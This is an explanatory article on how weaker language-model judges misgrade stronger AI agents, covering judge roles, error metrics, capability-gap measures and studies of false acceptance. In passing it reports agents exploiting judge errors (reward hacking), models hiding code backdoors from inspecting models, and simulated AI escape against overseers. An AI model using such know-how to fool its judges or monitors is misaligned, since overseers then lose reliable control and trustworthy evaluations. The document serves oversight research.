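# Systematic Errors When Weaker Language Models Judge Stronger AI Agents

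## How language models judge agents, and what counts as an error

When one large language model grades another's work, researchers call the grader a judge and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work poorly for open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers came to rely on judges to compare models, filter synthetic training data and supply rewards in training.

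Much of the work that judges now grade comes from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The judge is often cheaper and weaker than the agent it grades. Its errors matter most when they are systematic, meaning that they go in the same direction on the same kind of work. Random errors largely cancel out over a thousand verdicts, but systematic errors do not, and an agent trained on the verdicts can learn to exploit them.

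### Where a judge sits in an agent pipeline

An agent consists of a language model, which chooses what to do next, and a program called the harness or scaffold, which runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, an agent may report that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

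Developers build a pipeline around the agent. The agent works on the tasks it is given, checks determine whether its actions and results go any further, and some of the results may be used in training. A judge can do four jobs in this pipeline: score finished runs, approve or block an action or a release, criticise work during a run, and supply the reward in training.

Scoring is the most familiar of these. In the benchmark *APEX-Agents* (2026), eight agents each attempted 480 tasks eight times, producing 30,720 trajectories. Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked the outputs against each task's rubric, one criterion at a time.

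A gate holds something back until the judge approves it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in the company's coding agent. Before a shell command, a web request or another potentially harmful action runs, a model gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar gate, and such gates are now common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the judge blocked 89%.

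Other judges check work after it is finished. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Development teams also use a judge to compare a new version of an agent with the current one before release. Li (2026) tests this practice in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*.

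A judge that criticizes an agent during a run must be able to assess a single step. In the dataset from *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives what the agent knew at that step and what the agent then did. It writes a short critique and marks the step as faulty or sound. Like any judge that has to intervene during a run, it cannot see how the run ends.

During training, the judge's score serves as the reward, so high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a service, since marked for retirement, in which a separate model grades each output of the model being trained. The sample configuration uses a small model, o4-mini, as the grader, with scores from 0 to 1.

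### What the judge can see

You et al. write the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is whatever else the developer supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. Both inputs vary widely. Li's judges of coding agents received the repository's name, the issue to fix and the patch (the agent's change to the code). His judges of customer-service agents received the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls. The judge in *APEX-Agents* received the task, the output, a log of changes and one rubric criterion, but no trajectory.

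More input can make a judge worse. Anthropic shows its gating judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to let an action through. When the developers included the prose and the tool results, the judge did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

Some judges also receive a correct answer to compare with. A reference-free judge receives only the task and the work, so it must infer from its own knowledge what a correct result would look like. If it has only text, it may also lack the fact that determines whether the work is correct. You et al. give files, database records and the results of running code as examples of evidence that a trajectory can leave out.

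### Why the judge is often the smaller model

People use language models to judge agents mainly because there are too many runs to review by hand. Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate that a human needs about two hours to annotate one agent's run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. A strong model is much faster, but still expensive at scale. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compared two ways of finding the first wrong step in a run. Claude Sonnet 5, prompted as a judge, cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per 1,000 runs and typically took 7 to 10 seconds per run. A decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text, cost between $0.06 and $0.73 per 1,000 runs and took about 0.3 seconds per run.

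A judge that supervises training has to score many separate actions, as *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) points out, and this multiplies the resources that judging takes. A judge used as a gate delays the actions it reviews. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested mainly small models as safety judges, explaining that the largest ones are too slow, and their throughput too low, for working pipelines.

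Another argument is that a weaker judge should be good enough because checking is easier than doing. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct code change can take a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one well-chosen test. Their reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used by the model that wrote the code. But when they reduced the amount of computation the reviewer could use, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

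An early test of the same idea was less encouraging. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) took hard questions with checkable answers, drew several answers to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly. This gave 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit for a pair if it contradicted itself. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when told to work out its own answer first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model at its highest setting, scored 81%.

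The pairs were designed to be hard for GPT-4o. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers instead, its own score as a judge dropped to 45%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% of the original questions unaided, almost exactly its judging score on the first set of pairs, and GPT-4o solved 55%. Solving and judging scores differed more within subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding questions but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o judged better than it solved in mathematics (75% against 59%). Newer models have long overtaken these, and a pair of short answers is much simpler than an agent's run, but the results give little reason to assume that a model can reliably check work it could not have done.

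### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "false positive"

If a verdict is a plain pass or fail, and the work is either right or wrong, there are four possibilities.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is right** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Work is wrong** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

Many papers call the two errors "false positives" and "false negatives", which is confusing because a "positive" is whatever the detector is meant to find. Li's judges are meant to detect success, so a false positive is a wrong patch that passed. Anthropic's gating judge is meant to detect danger, so a false positive is a harmless action that it blocked, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it allowed. Papers on judging usually count success as the positive, while papers on security usually count danger. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad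 Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, since it is about judging but counts a detected failure as the positive.

Naming errors by the verdict keeps their meaning the same whatever the detector was looking for. A false acceptance occurs when the judge passes incorrect work, and a false rejection occurs when it fails correct work. A false alarm is a false rejection in which the judge gives a security or policy warning about safe code or a safe action.

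### Thresholds and discrimination

A judge's pass or fail verdict is often based on a score. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model reads a trajectory and must answer SUCCESS or FAIL, and the score comes from the probabilities it assigns to those two words. The judge accepts work that scores above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces how much incorrect work the judge accepts but increases how much correct work it rejects.

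A judge can therefore fail because its threshold is in the wrong place or because its scores do not separate right work from wrong. How well the scores separate the two is called discrimination, which has two common measures.

AUC (area under the curve, also called AUROC) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen piece of correct work higher than a randomly chosen piece of incorrect work. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so it does not depend on which one is in use.

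The Youden index describes the judge at one particular threshold. It is the acceptance rate on right work minus the acceptance rate on wrong work:

J = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong work equally often, such as one that accepts everything, has J = 0.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a case where the Youden index and AUC give different results. A small decision model, Kev-4B, estimated the probability that a web agent had caused unintended side effects. No estimate exceeded 0.425, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 the model flagged nothing and its Youden index was 0. Its AUC was 0.617, which means the estimates held a little information that a lower threshold would have made usable, though this AUC is based on only 19 runs with side effects. On a different question, whether the agent had repeated itself needlessly,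 the same model had an AUC of 0.930.

Anthropic's gate shows the reverse, since adding a second pass mostly exchanged one type of error for the other and hardly changed discrimination. The quick first pass alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower second pass added, the gate blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. The Youden index is about 0.85 before and 0.83 after, a negligible difference given that the dangerous set contains only 52 actions.

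Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each error costs. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to report a bug only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, and so to maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so a deployed reviewer should flag problems sparingly. An over-sensitive judge is arguably acceptable in training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more.

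Changing the threshold cannot fix a judge whose scores do not separate successes from failures. On the customer-service conversations, Li found that GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failures and rejected 19% of the successes, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 7% of the failures and rejected 79% of the successes. GPT-5 mini looks lenient and GPT-6 Sol looks severe, but their Youden indices at these settings are similarly poor, roughly 0.24 and 0.14.

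### What an accepted patch is worth

A developer cannot tell from error rates alone how far to trust an acceptance. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patches are right, and that a judge accepts 66% of the wrong ones and rejects 13% of the right ones. These error rates are about the medians that Li measured for GPT-5 mini on coding agents. The judge accepts 348 right patches and 396 wrong ones, so 53% of the 744 patches it accepts are wrong.

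The judge's verdicts give a success rate of 74%, but the true rate is 40%. The judge is correct on 552 patches, fewer than the 600 it would get right by rejecting every patch. Its Youden index is 0.87 − 0.66 = 0.21.

The same judge looks quite different if the share of right patches, the base rate, changes.

| Right patches in 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
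|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 594 | 87% |
| 400 | 348 | 396 | 53% |
| 800 | 696 | 132 | 16% |

The judged success rate equals the false-acceptance rate plus J times the true success rate (here 0.66 + 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.744). Statistical corrections of judge scores solve this equation for the true success rate.

### Errors in the reference labels

All of these rates depend on knowing which work is right. Researchers compare the judge's verdict with a reference label, such as a test result, the final state of a database or an expert's decision, but the label can be wrong too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. In another benchmark, some tests checked for a script at a file path that the task instructions didn't give. Experts also disagree with each other.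 In the set of web-agent runs that Li reanalysed, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 runs that both had labelled.

Li also checked how much bad labels might explain the judges' apparent errors on code. He had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample of patches, showing it the maintainers' own fix but not the test results. GPT-5.5 disputed the label on 23.4% of the patches that had failed their tests but that most judges had accepted, and on 49.1% of those that had passed but that most judges had rejected. Where the tests and all the judges agreed, it disputed about 3%. Some of the judges' apparent errors, especially false rejections, are therefore probably errors in the tests. Adjusting for the disputed labels lowered GPT-5 mini's average false-acceptance rate across the coding agents only slightly, from 60.6% to 56.6%. However, GPT-5.5 may share some of the judges' blind spots.

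## What a capability gap is, and whether it causes judging errors

The capability gap is the difference in ability between a judge and the agent it judges. Many researchers expect a judge to make more errors as the gap widens. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model in training exploits its judge's errors more when the judge is weaker than the model. Testing this expectation requires a measure of ability, and researchers use at least four: task accuracy, Elo rating, parameter count, and how well the judge can tell correct from incorrect work by the specific agent it is judging.

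### Measuring the gap

The most direct measure of a capability gap is the difference between the judge's and the judged model's solve rates on the same tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this difference for five pairs of models, on competitive programming problems and on abstract grid puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

| Tasks | Judged model | Judge | Judged model solves | Judge solves | Gap in points |
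|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 |

A gap measured this way applies only to the tasks tested, and it can reverse. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge solved about 66% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than the model it was grading, but that model overtook it soon after training began.

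Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise many wins and losses in one number. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player 400 points behind should win about 9% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. These ratings cover a broad mix of tasks but partly reflect what people like to read.

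Parameter count is easy to look up for open models, but it is a poor guide to ability. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion both scored 46.3% on business and finance questions, with answers marked by financial professionals. On a set of mathematics and reasoning questions, the Llama model scored 85.0% and the Qwen model 67.5%.

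The last measure is judging performance itself, usually the judge's AUC on one agent's outputs. A judge's AUC can differ from agent to agent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested four judges on school mathematics answers from two models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. All four did worse on the larger model's answers. For one judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, AUC fell from 0.740 to 0.677.

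Wang also combines AUC with task accuracy:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(agent's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here a positive number means the judge is ahead. The zero point is somewhat arbitrary, though, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but an accuracy near 0 on open-ended problems.

A judge can be far behind on one of these measures but level or slightly ahead on another. Wang paired the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 61% of the test problems, with Qwen3-0.6B, a judge that had 0.39 times as many parameters but solved 58.5% of the problems. This judge's AUC on the model's answers was 0.702, compared with 0.677 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 60.5%. Wang calculated no confidence interval for the difference in AUC, and it may just be noise.

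### The argument for more false acceptances

The usual argument has three premises:

1. A judge without a correct answer to compare with must partly solve the task itself.
2. A stronger agent gets the easier tasks right, so its remaining errors lie mostly on tasks that the judge cannot solve.
3. A stronger agent's wrong work contains fewer visible signs of error, such as contradictions or slips in arithmetic.

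If all this is true, the judge can neither reliably work out the answer itself nor find an obvious mistake in the agent's work, so it accepts more incorrect work as the gap grows. This conclusion also depends on the judge accepting work when it finds nothing wrong. A judge that rejected whatever it could not confirm would instead reject correct work.

Most of the evidence comes from single answers to questions in mathematics, finance, logic and general knowledge. An agent's run is longer and gives a judge more to check, so the error rates below may not apply to agents, even where the mechanisms do.

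### Grading questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues directly tested the link between solving a question and grading answers to it. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human verdicts, and the researchers dropped the 14% with no clear consensus. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself.

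The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts when it had no reference answer. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In single grading, the judge marked one answer as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one.

| Judge | Single: judge had answered correctly | Single: judge had answered wrongly | Pairwise: judge had answered correctly | Pairwise: judge had answered wrongly |
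|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

All five judges did worse on questions they had failed, though for Yi 1.5 the difference in single grading is within the margin of error. Giving the judges a correct reference answer restored most of the lost agreement, which suggests that they did worse mainly because they lacked the answer, and not because those questions are harder to grade for some other reason. However, the argument is about false acceptances, and kappa does not distinguish them from false rejections.

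*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of error. In the study, 14 open models and GPT-4o each judged answers from all 15 models. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict, without seeing a reference answer.

The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the answer they were judging. This supports the first premise, but they often erred in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. In 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution and then marked down an answer that disagreed with it.

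Suppose a judge always picks a wrong option on three-option questions and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every right answer. When the judged model is also wrong, there are only two wrong options, so by chance their answers match half the time and the judge accepts. Its Youden index is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is worse than accepting everything. Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation for judges that scored below chance on the study's hardest reasoning questions.

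Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. This relationship was strong and close to linear on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems, better solvers were hardly better judges, and balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate on right answers and the rejection rate on wrong ones, so 0.65 corresponds to a Youden index of 0.30. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1, so being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to catch someone else's mistake in it.

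### Where a stronger agent's errors lie

How many of an agent's failures are on tasks that the judge cannot solve? Solve rates give only a lower limit. If the agent solves a share *a* of the tasks and the judge solves a share *b*, then the judge can solve at most *b* of the tasks that the agent failed. The share of the agent's failures that are beyond the judge is therefore at least

1 − b/(1 − a)

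For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the puzzles, this minimum is 1 − 0.125/0.375, or two thirds. For the two Claude models it is 27%. For all three programming pairs the formula gives a negative number, so in principle the judge could solve every problem the stronger model failed. A gap of nine points therefore does not guarantee any overlap, but the real overlap is probably much larger than these minimums, since problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

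Even where the second premise holds, it may not lead to false acceptances. Zhou and colleagues ranked their problems by difficulty, measured by the average solve rate of all 15 models. On harder problems the judges rejected a larger share of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend.

The exceptions were two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Both caught more wrong answers on easier problems, as the argument requires. Because long reasoning is now common, their results may represent current judges better than the other models' results do, but two models from one family are weak evidence.

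### Fewer visible mistakes

The third premise has the best support. To compare models fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and measured how often the wrong answers were rejected. The problems were therefore the same for every model, and only the wrong answers differed.

Judges accepted a much larger share of wrong answers when those answers came from stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false-acceptance rate was 32% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for answers from Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all the judges, including the two that reasoned at length. Acceptance of right answers rose only slightly, because most judges already accepted more than 70% of them. The judges therefore became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as well as more lenient. With a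 false-acceptance rate of 83%, the Youden index cannot exceed 0.17, even if the judge accepts every right answer.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause in 98,782 wrong answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini check each one for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and a missing final answer. Wrong answers from more capable models were less likely to contain any of these surface errors. In the examples they examined, a strong model typically missed a case early and then reasoned consistently from there, so the solution looked sound.

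The checker that counted the mistakes was itself a small language model. If small models overlook mistakes in polished work, the count will be too low for the polished answers, which are the ones that matter here. The checker was told that every answer was wrong, which should help.

Engels and colleagues found that, contrary to the premise, more capable models don't always produce less detectable flaws. The researchers asked models to hide a backdoor in a program, meaning code that passes the program's normal tests but gives a wrong output for an input the model has chosen. Another model then inspected the code. Stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. The backdoors were simple, and people could often spot them, so this result may be weak evidence about subtler sabotage.

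### When checking is easier than solving

One objection is that checking is easier than doing, as Trębacz and colleagues argue for code. In Elasky and colleagues' figures for programs and puzzles, the stronger model in each pair solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but was correct 76% to 91% of the time when checking proposed answers.

These two ranges are not directly comparable. A checker chooses between only two verdicts, and one that accepted every answer would score about as high as the share of answers that were right. That share is around 60% to 74%, since the proposed answers came from the same model. The checkers clearly did better than this, but the advantage is smaller than it looks. The checkers were also the stronger models, checking work at their own level. All five showed the advantage, yet in two of the five pairs their criticism did not help the weaker judge.

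The objection is strongest when the work includes something the judge can check for itself, such as prime factors it can multiply or a program it can run. It is weaker when the judge only reads text, as in *JudgeBench*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged answers about as well as it solved the problems itself.

### When judge and agent share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that seems to contradict the whole argument. They studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

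Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as the answer key and scored the others against it. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The reason is a simple identity:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(agent right, judge wrong)

The judge gives a weaker agent credit for the errors they share, and it marks a stronger agent wrong on every question that the agent gets right and the judge gets wrong.

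But the false-acceptance rate can still rise as the agent gets stronger. Suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The weaker agent gets 50 wrong, including 25 of the 30 that the judge gets wrong. The stronger agent gets only 10 wrong, all of which the judge also gets wrong. When the judge and an agent are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| Per 100 questions | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
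|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 20 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 60% | 76% |

The judge overrates the weaker agent by 10 points and underrates the stronger one by 14, yet its false-acceptance rate is 30% for the weaker agent and 60% for the stronger one. An accepted answer from the stronger agent is still safer to rely on because that agent makes so few errors. Of the answers the judge accepts, 8% of the stronger agent's are wrong, compared with 25% of the weaker agent's.

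An answer key also only roughly approximates a judge that reads the agent's reasoning. The judges that Zhou and colleagues tested accepted a slightly higher share of correct answers when the answers came from stronger models, so real judges probably underrate strong agents less than Kim and colleagues' method implies.

Shared errors weaken the idea that a judge as capable as the agent would solve the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they got worse at checking their own work and better at checking work from other model families. A judge's similarity to the agent therefore matters as well as its capability.

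### The gap or the judge's own skill

Most studies also cannot separate the gap from the ability of the judge or the agent. With a fixed judge, any increase in the agent's ability also increases the gap. This applies to each of Zhou and colleagues' judges and to Li's study. Li found that false acceptance rises with capability across 35 coding agents, but calls this an association. Kenton and colleagues tried a weaker judge, which both widens the gap and lowers the judge's skill. Wang's training experiment crossed two models with several judges and linked the depth of exploitation to the judge's AUC, but it had too few combinations to rule out the gap as an explanation.

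A comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) suggests that the capability gap does not fully explain judging errors. Its judges chose between two responses by the same model, one produced with a user's feedback and one without, on a set where the response with feedback should win. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 80.8% of the time for the small model Qwen3-8B but only 54.6% of the time for a much larger model, which fits the gap argument. However, each model also judged its own responses, which makes the gap in size and solve rate zero. Qwen3-8B was correct 67.6% of the time and the larger model 54.4%. If the gap alone determined accuracy, these two figures should be about equal. The two models' response pairs were different, though, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

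Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that the agent's capability matters. They compared GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as judges that filter out wrong answers. As the judged model became stronger, GPT-4o's advantage in rejecting wrong answers shrank. When the judged model was strong, filtering with either judge raised accuracy by at most about 10 points.

Weaker judges can still be good enough for some purposes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had models from one half-year compare answers from the next half-year's models in pairs, and used the results to predict how capable the newer models were. Switching among the three strongest available judges changed the squared prediction error by a median of 0.30, much less than the 0.78 difference between pairwise comparison and scoring answers one at a time. Because all three judges were among the best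 of their period, this is a weak test of how a large capability gap affects judging.

Engels and colleagues' model makes it possible to state when the gap alone should matter. They treat oversight as a game between a judge and an opponent that tries to defeat it. Each player has a rating for general ability and another for skill at the particular game. Skill stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off when more ability no longer helps. In the middle region, write the judge's skill as c + m·g and the opponent's as d + k·h, where g and h are their general ratings. The judge's chance of winning depends on the difference in skill, which is

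(c − d) + (m − k)·g − k·(h − g)

The last term contains the gap, h − g. If m equals k, so that general ability is worth the same to both sides, the two players' abilities matter only through the gap. If k is zero, the gap drops out and only the judge's ability matters. When two models debated a question and a third judged the debate, Engels and colleagues found roughly the second case, since stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not.

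The researchers used their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 Elo points above the first judge. Their estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge that guesses would be right half the time.

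These success rates also assume a chain of judges rather than a single weak one. Each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next judge, and the number of steps is chosen to give the best overall result. Every step must succeed, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. It also assumes that Chatbot Arena ratings measure general ability and that the straight lines continue without levelling off. The opponents were models told to deceive or defeat the judge, whereas most of the wrong work a judge sees from an agent is an honest mistake.

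## Why the failures of stronger agents are accepted more often

When several agents fail the same task, judges tend to accept the stronger agents' failures more often. Zhou and colleagues observed this for single answers to questions, and Li tested whether it also holds for agents' work.

### Thirty-five coding agents and three judges

Li collected 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had screened for quality. All 35 used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that lets a model work through a command line, so they differed mainly in the model and its settings. The agents resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the 250 issues in the study, as measured by the repositories' own tests.

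The judges saw the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the rest of the trajectory. Li had planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through. The main analysis covers the 8,743 patches that the other three all judged.

| Judge | Median false acceptance | Lowest and highest for any agent | Median false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% | 9.6% |
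| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% | 22.2% |

The medians are high, but the figures vary widely between agents. With the same prompt, one judge rejected nearly all of one agent's failures and accepted nearly all of another's. The figures for the strongest agents are less certain because those agents had few failures to judge.

### Comparing failures on the same task

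Task difficulty could explain some of this spread. A strong agent fails mostly on hard issues, and a judge might accept more wrong patches on hard issues regardless of which agent wrote them.

Suppose a judge accepts 40% of wrong patches on easy issues and 80% on hard ones, regardless of which agent wrote them. A weak agent fails 60 easy issues and 40 hard ones, so the judge accepts 56 of its 100 failures, or 56%. A strong agent fails 5 easy issues and 35 hard ones, so the judge accepts 30 of its 40 failures, or 75%. The false-acceptance rate is 19 points higher for the strong agent because a larger share of its failures are on hard issues.

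To remove this effect, Li compared each failed patch only with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. For agent *a*, the contrast is

contrast(a) = average, over the issues *a* failed, of (verdict on *a*'s patch − share of other agents' failed patches that the judge accepted)

The verdict is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. In the example above, both agents would have an expected contrast of zero.

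Li then calculated the rank correlation between the agents' contrasts and their success rates, which averaged 0.82 over the three judges. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The contrasts were 21 to 26 points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the other half.

The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller. The Youden index therefore fell as agents' success rates rose, with a mean within-issue correlation of −0.75.

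Two checks make it less likely that the correlation is an artefact. When Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among patches for the same issue with the same test result, the average correlation dropped to about zero, and none of the 200 shuffles produced a correlation close to the real one. The correlation was also still 0.78 without empty patches, which weak agents sometimes submit. Every judge rejects these, so they could have made weak agents look easy to catch.

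### A second coding scaffold, and web agents

After seeing these results, Li ran a follow-up with eight submissions that used OpenHands, another coding scaffold. The judges, prompt and 250 issues stayed the same.

| Judge | Correlation, 35 mini-SWE-agent submissions | Correlation, 8 OpenHands submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.87 | 0.95 |
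| Mean | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Only four of the 40,320 possible orderings of the eight agents would give a mean correlation at least this strong in either direction. The mean stayed above 0.91 when any one submission was left out. The follow-up makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to one scaffold, but it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other issues, because Li reused the original ones.

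In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four agents on websites for shopping, office work and similar tasks, and had experts label each run. None of the judges they tested reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge accepted were failures.

Li reanalysed 1,106 of these runs, using released verdicts from 14 language-model judges and one rule-based evaluator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 33.0%, and Llama 3.3 the lowest, at 17.0%. All 15 evaluators accepted Claude's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and accepted Llama's less often, by 6.7 points.

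Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and Li's permutation test gave a p-value of 0.17. However, before reading any verdicts on the coding agents, Li wrote down a prediction that they would show the same pattern. The coding result is therefore stronger evidence than a pattern found by searching the data afterwards, although the prediction was stored in a private repository with no independent timestamp.

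### Why easy tasks have opposite effects

Li also looked at how false acceptance varies with the share of other agents that had solved the task. For web agents, the language-model judges accepted on average 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

Li predicted the same for code, but found that false acceptance was less common on issues that more agents solved. The fitted false-acceptance rate was 48 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 38 lower for GPT-5 mini and 39 lower for GPT-6 Sol on an issue that all other agents solved than on one that none of them solved.

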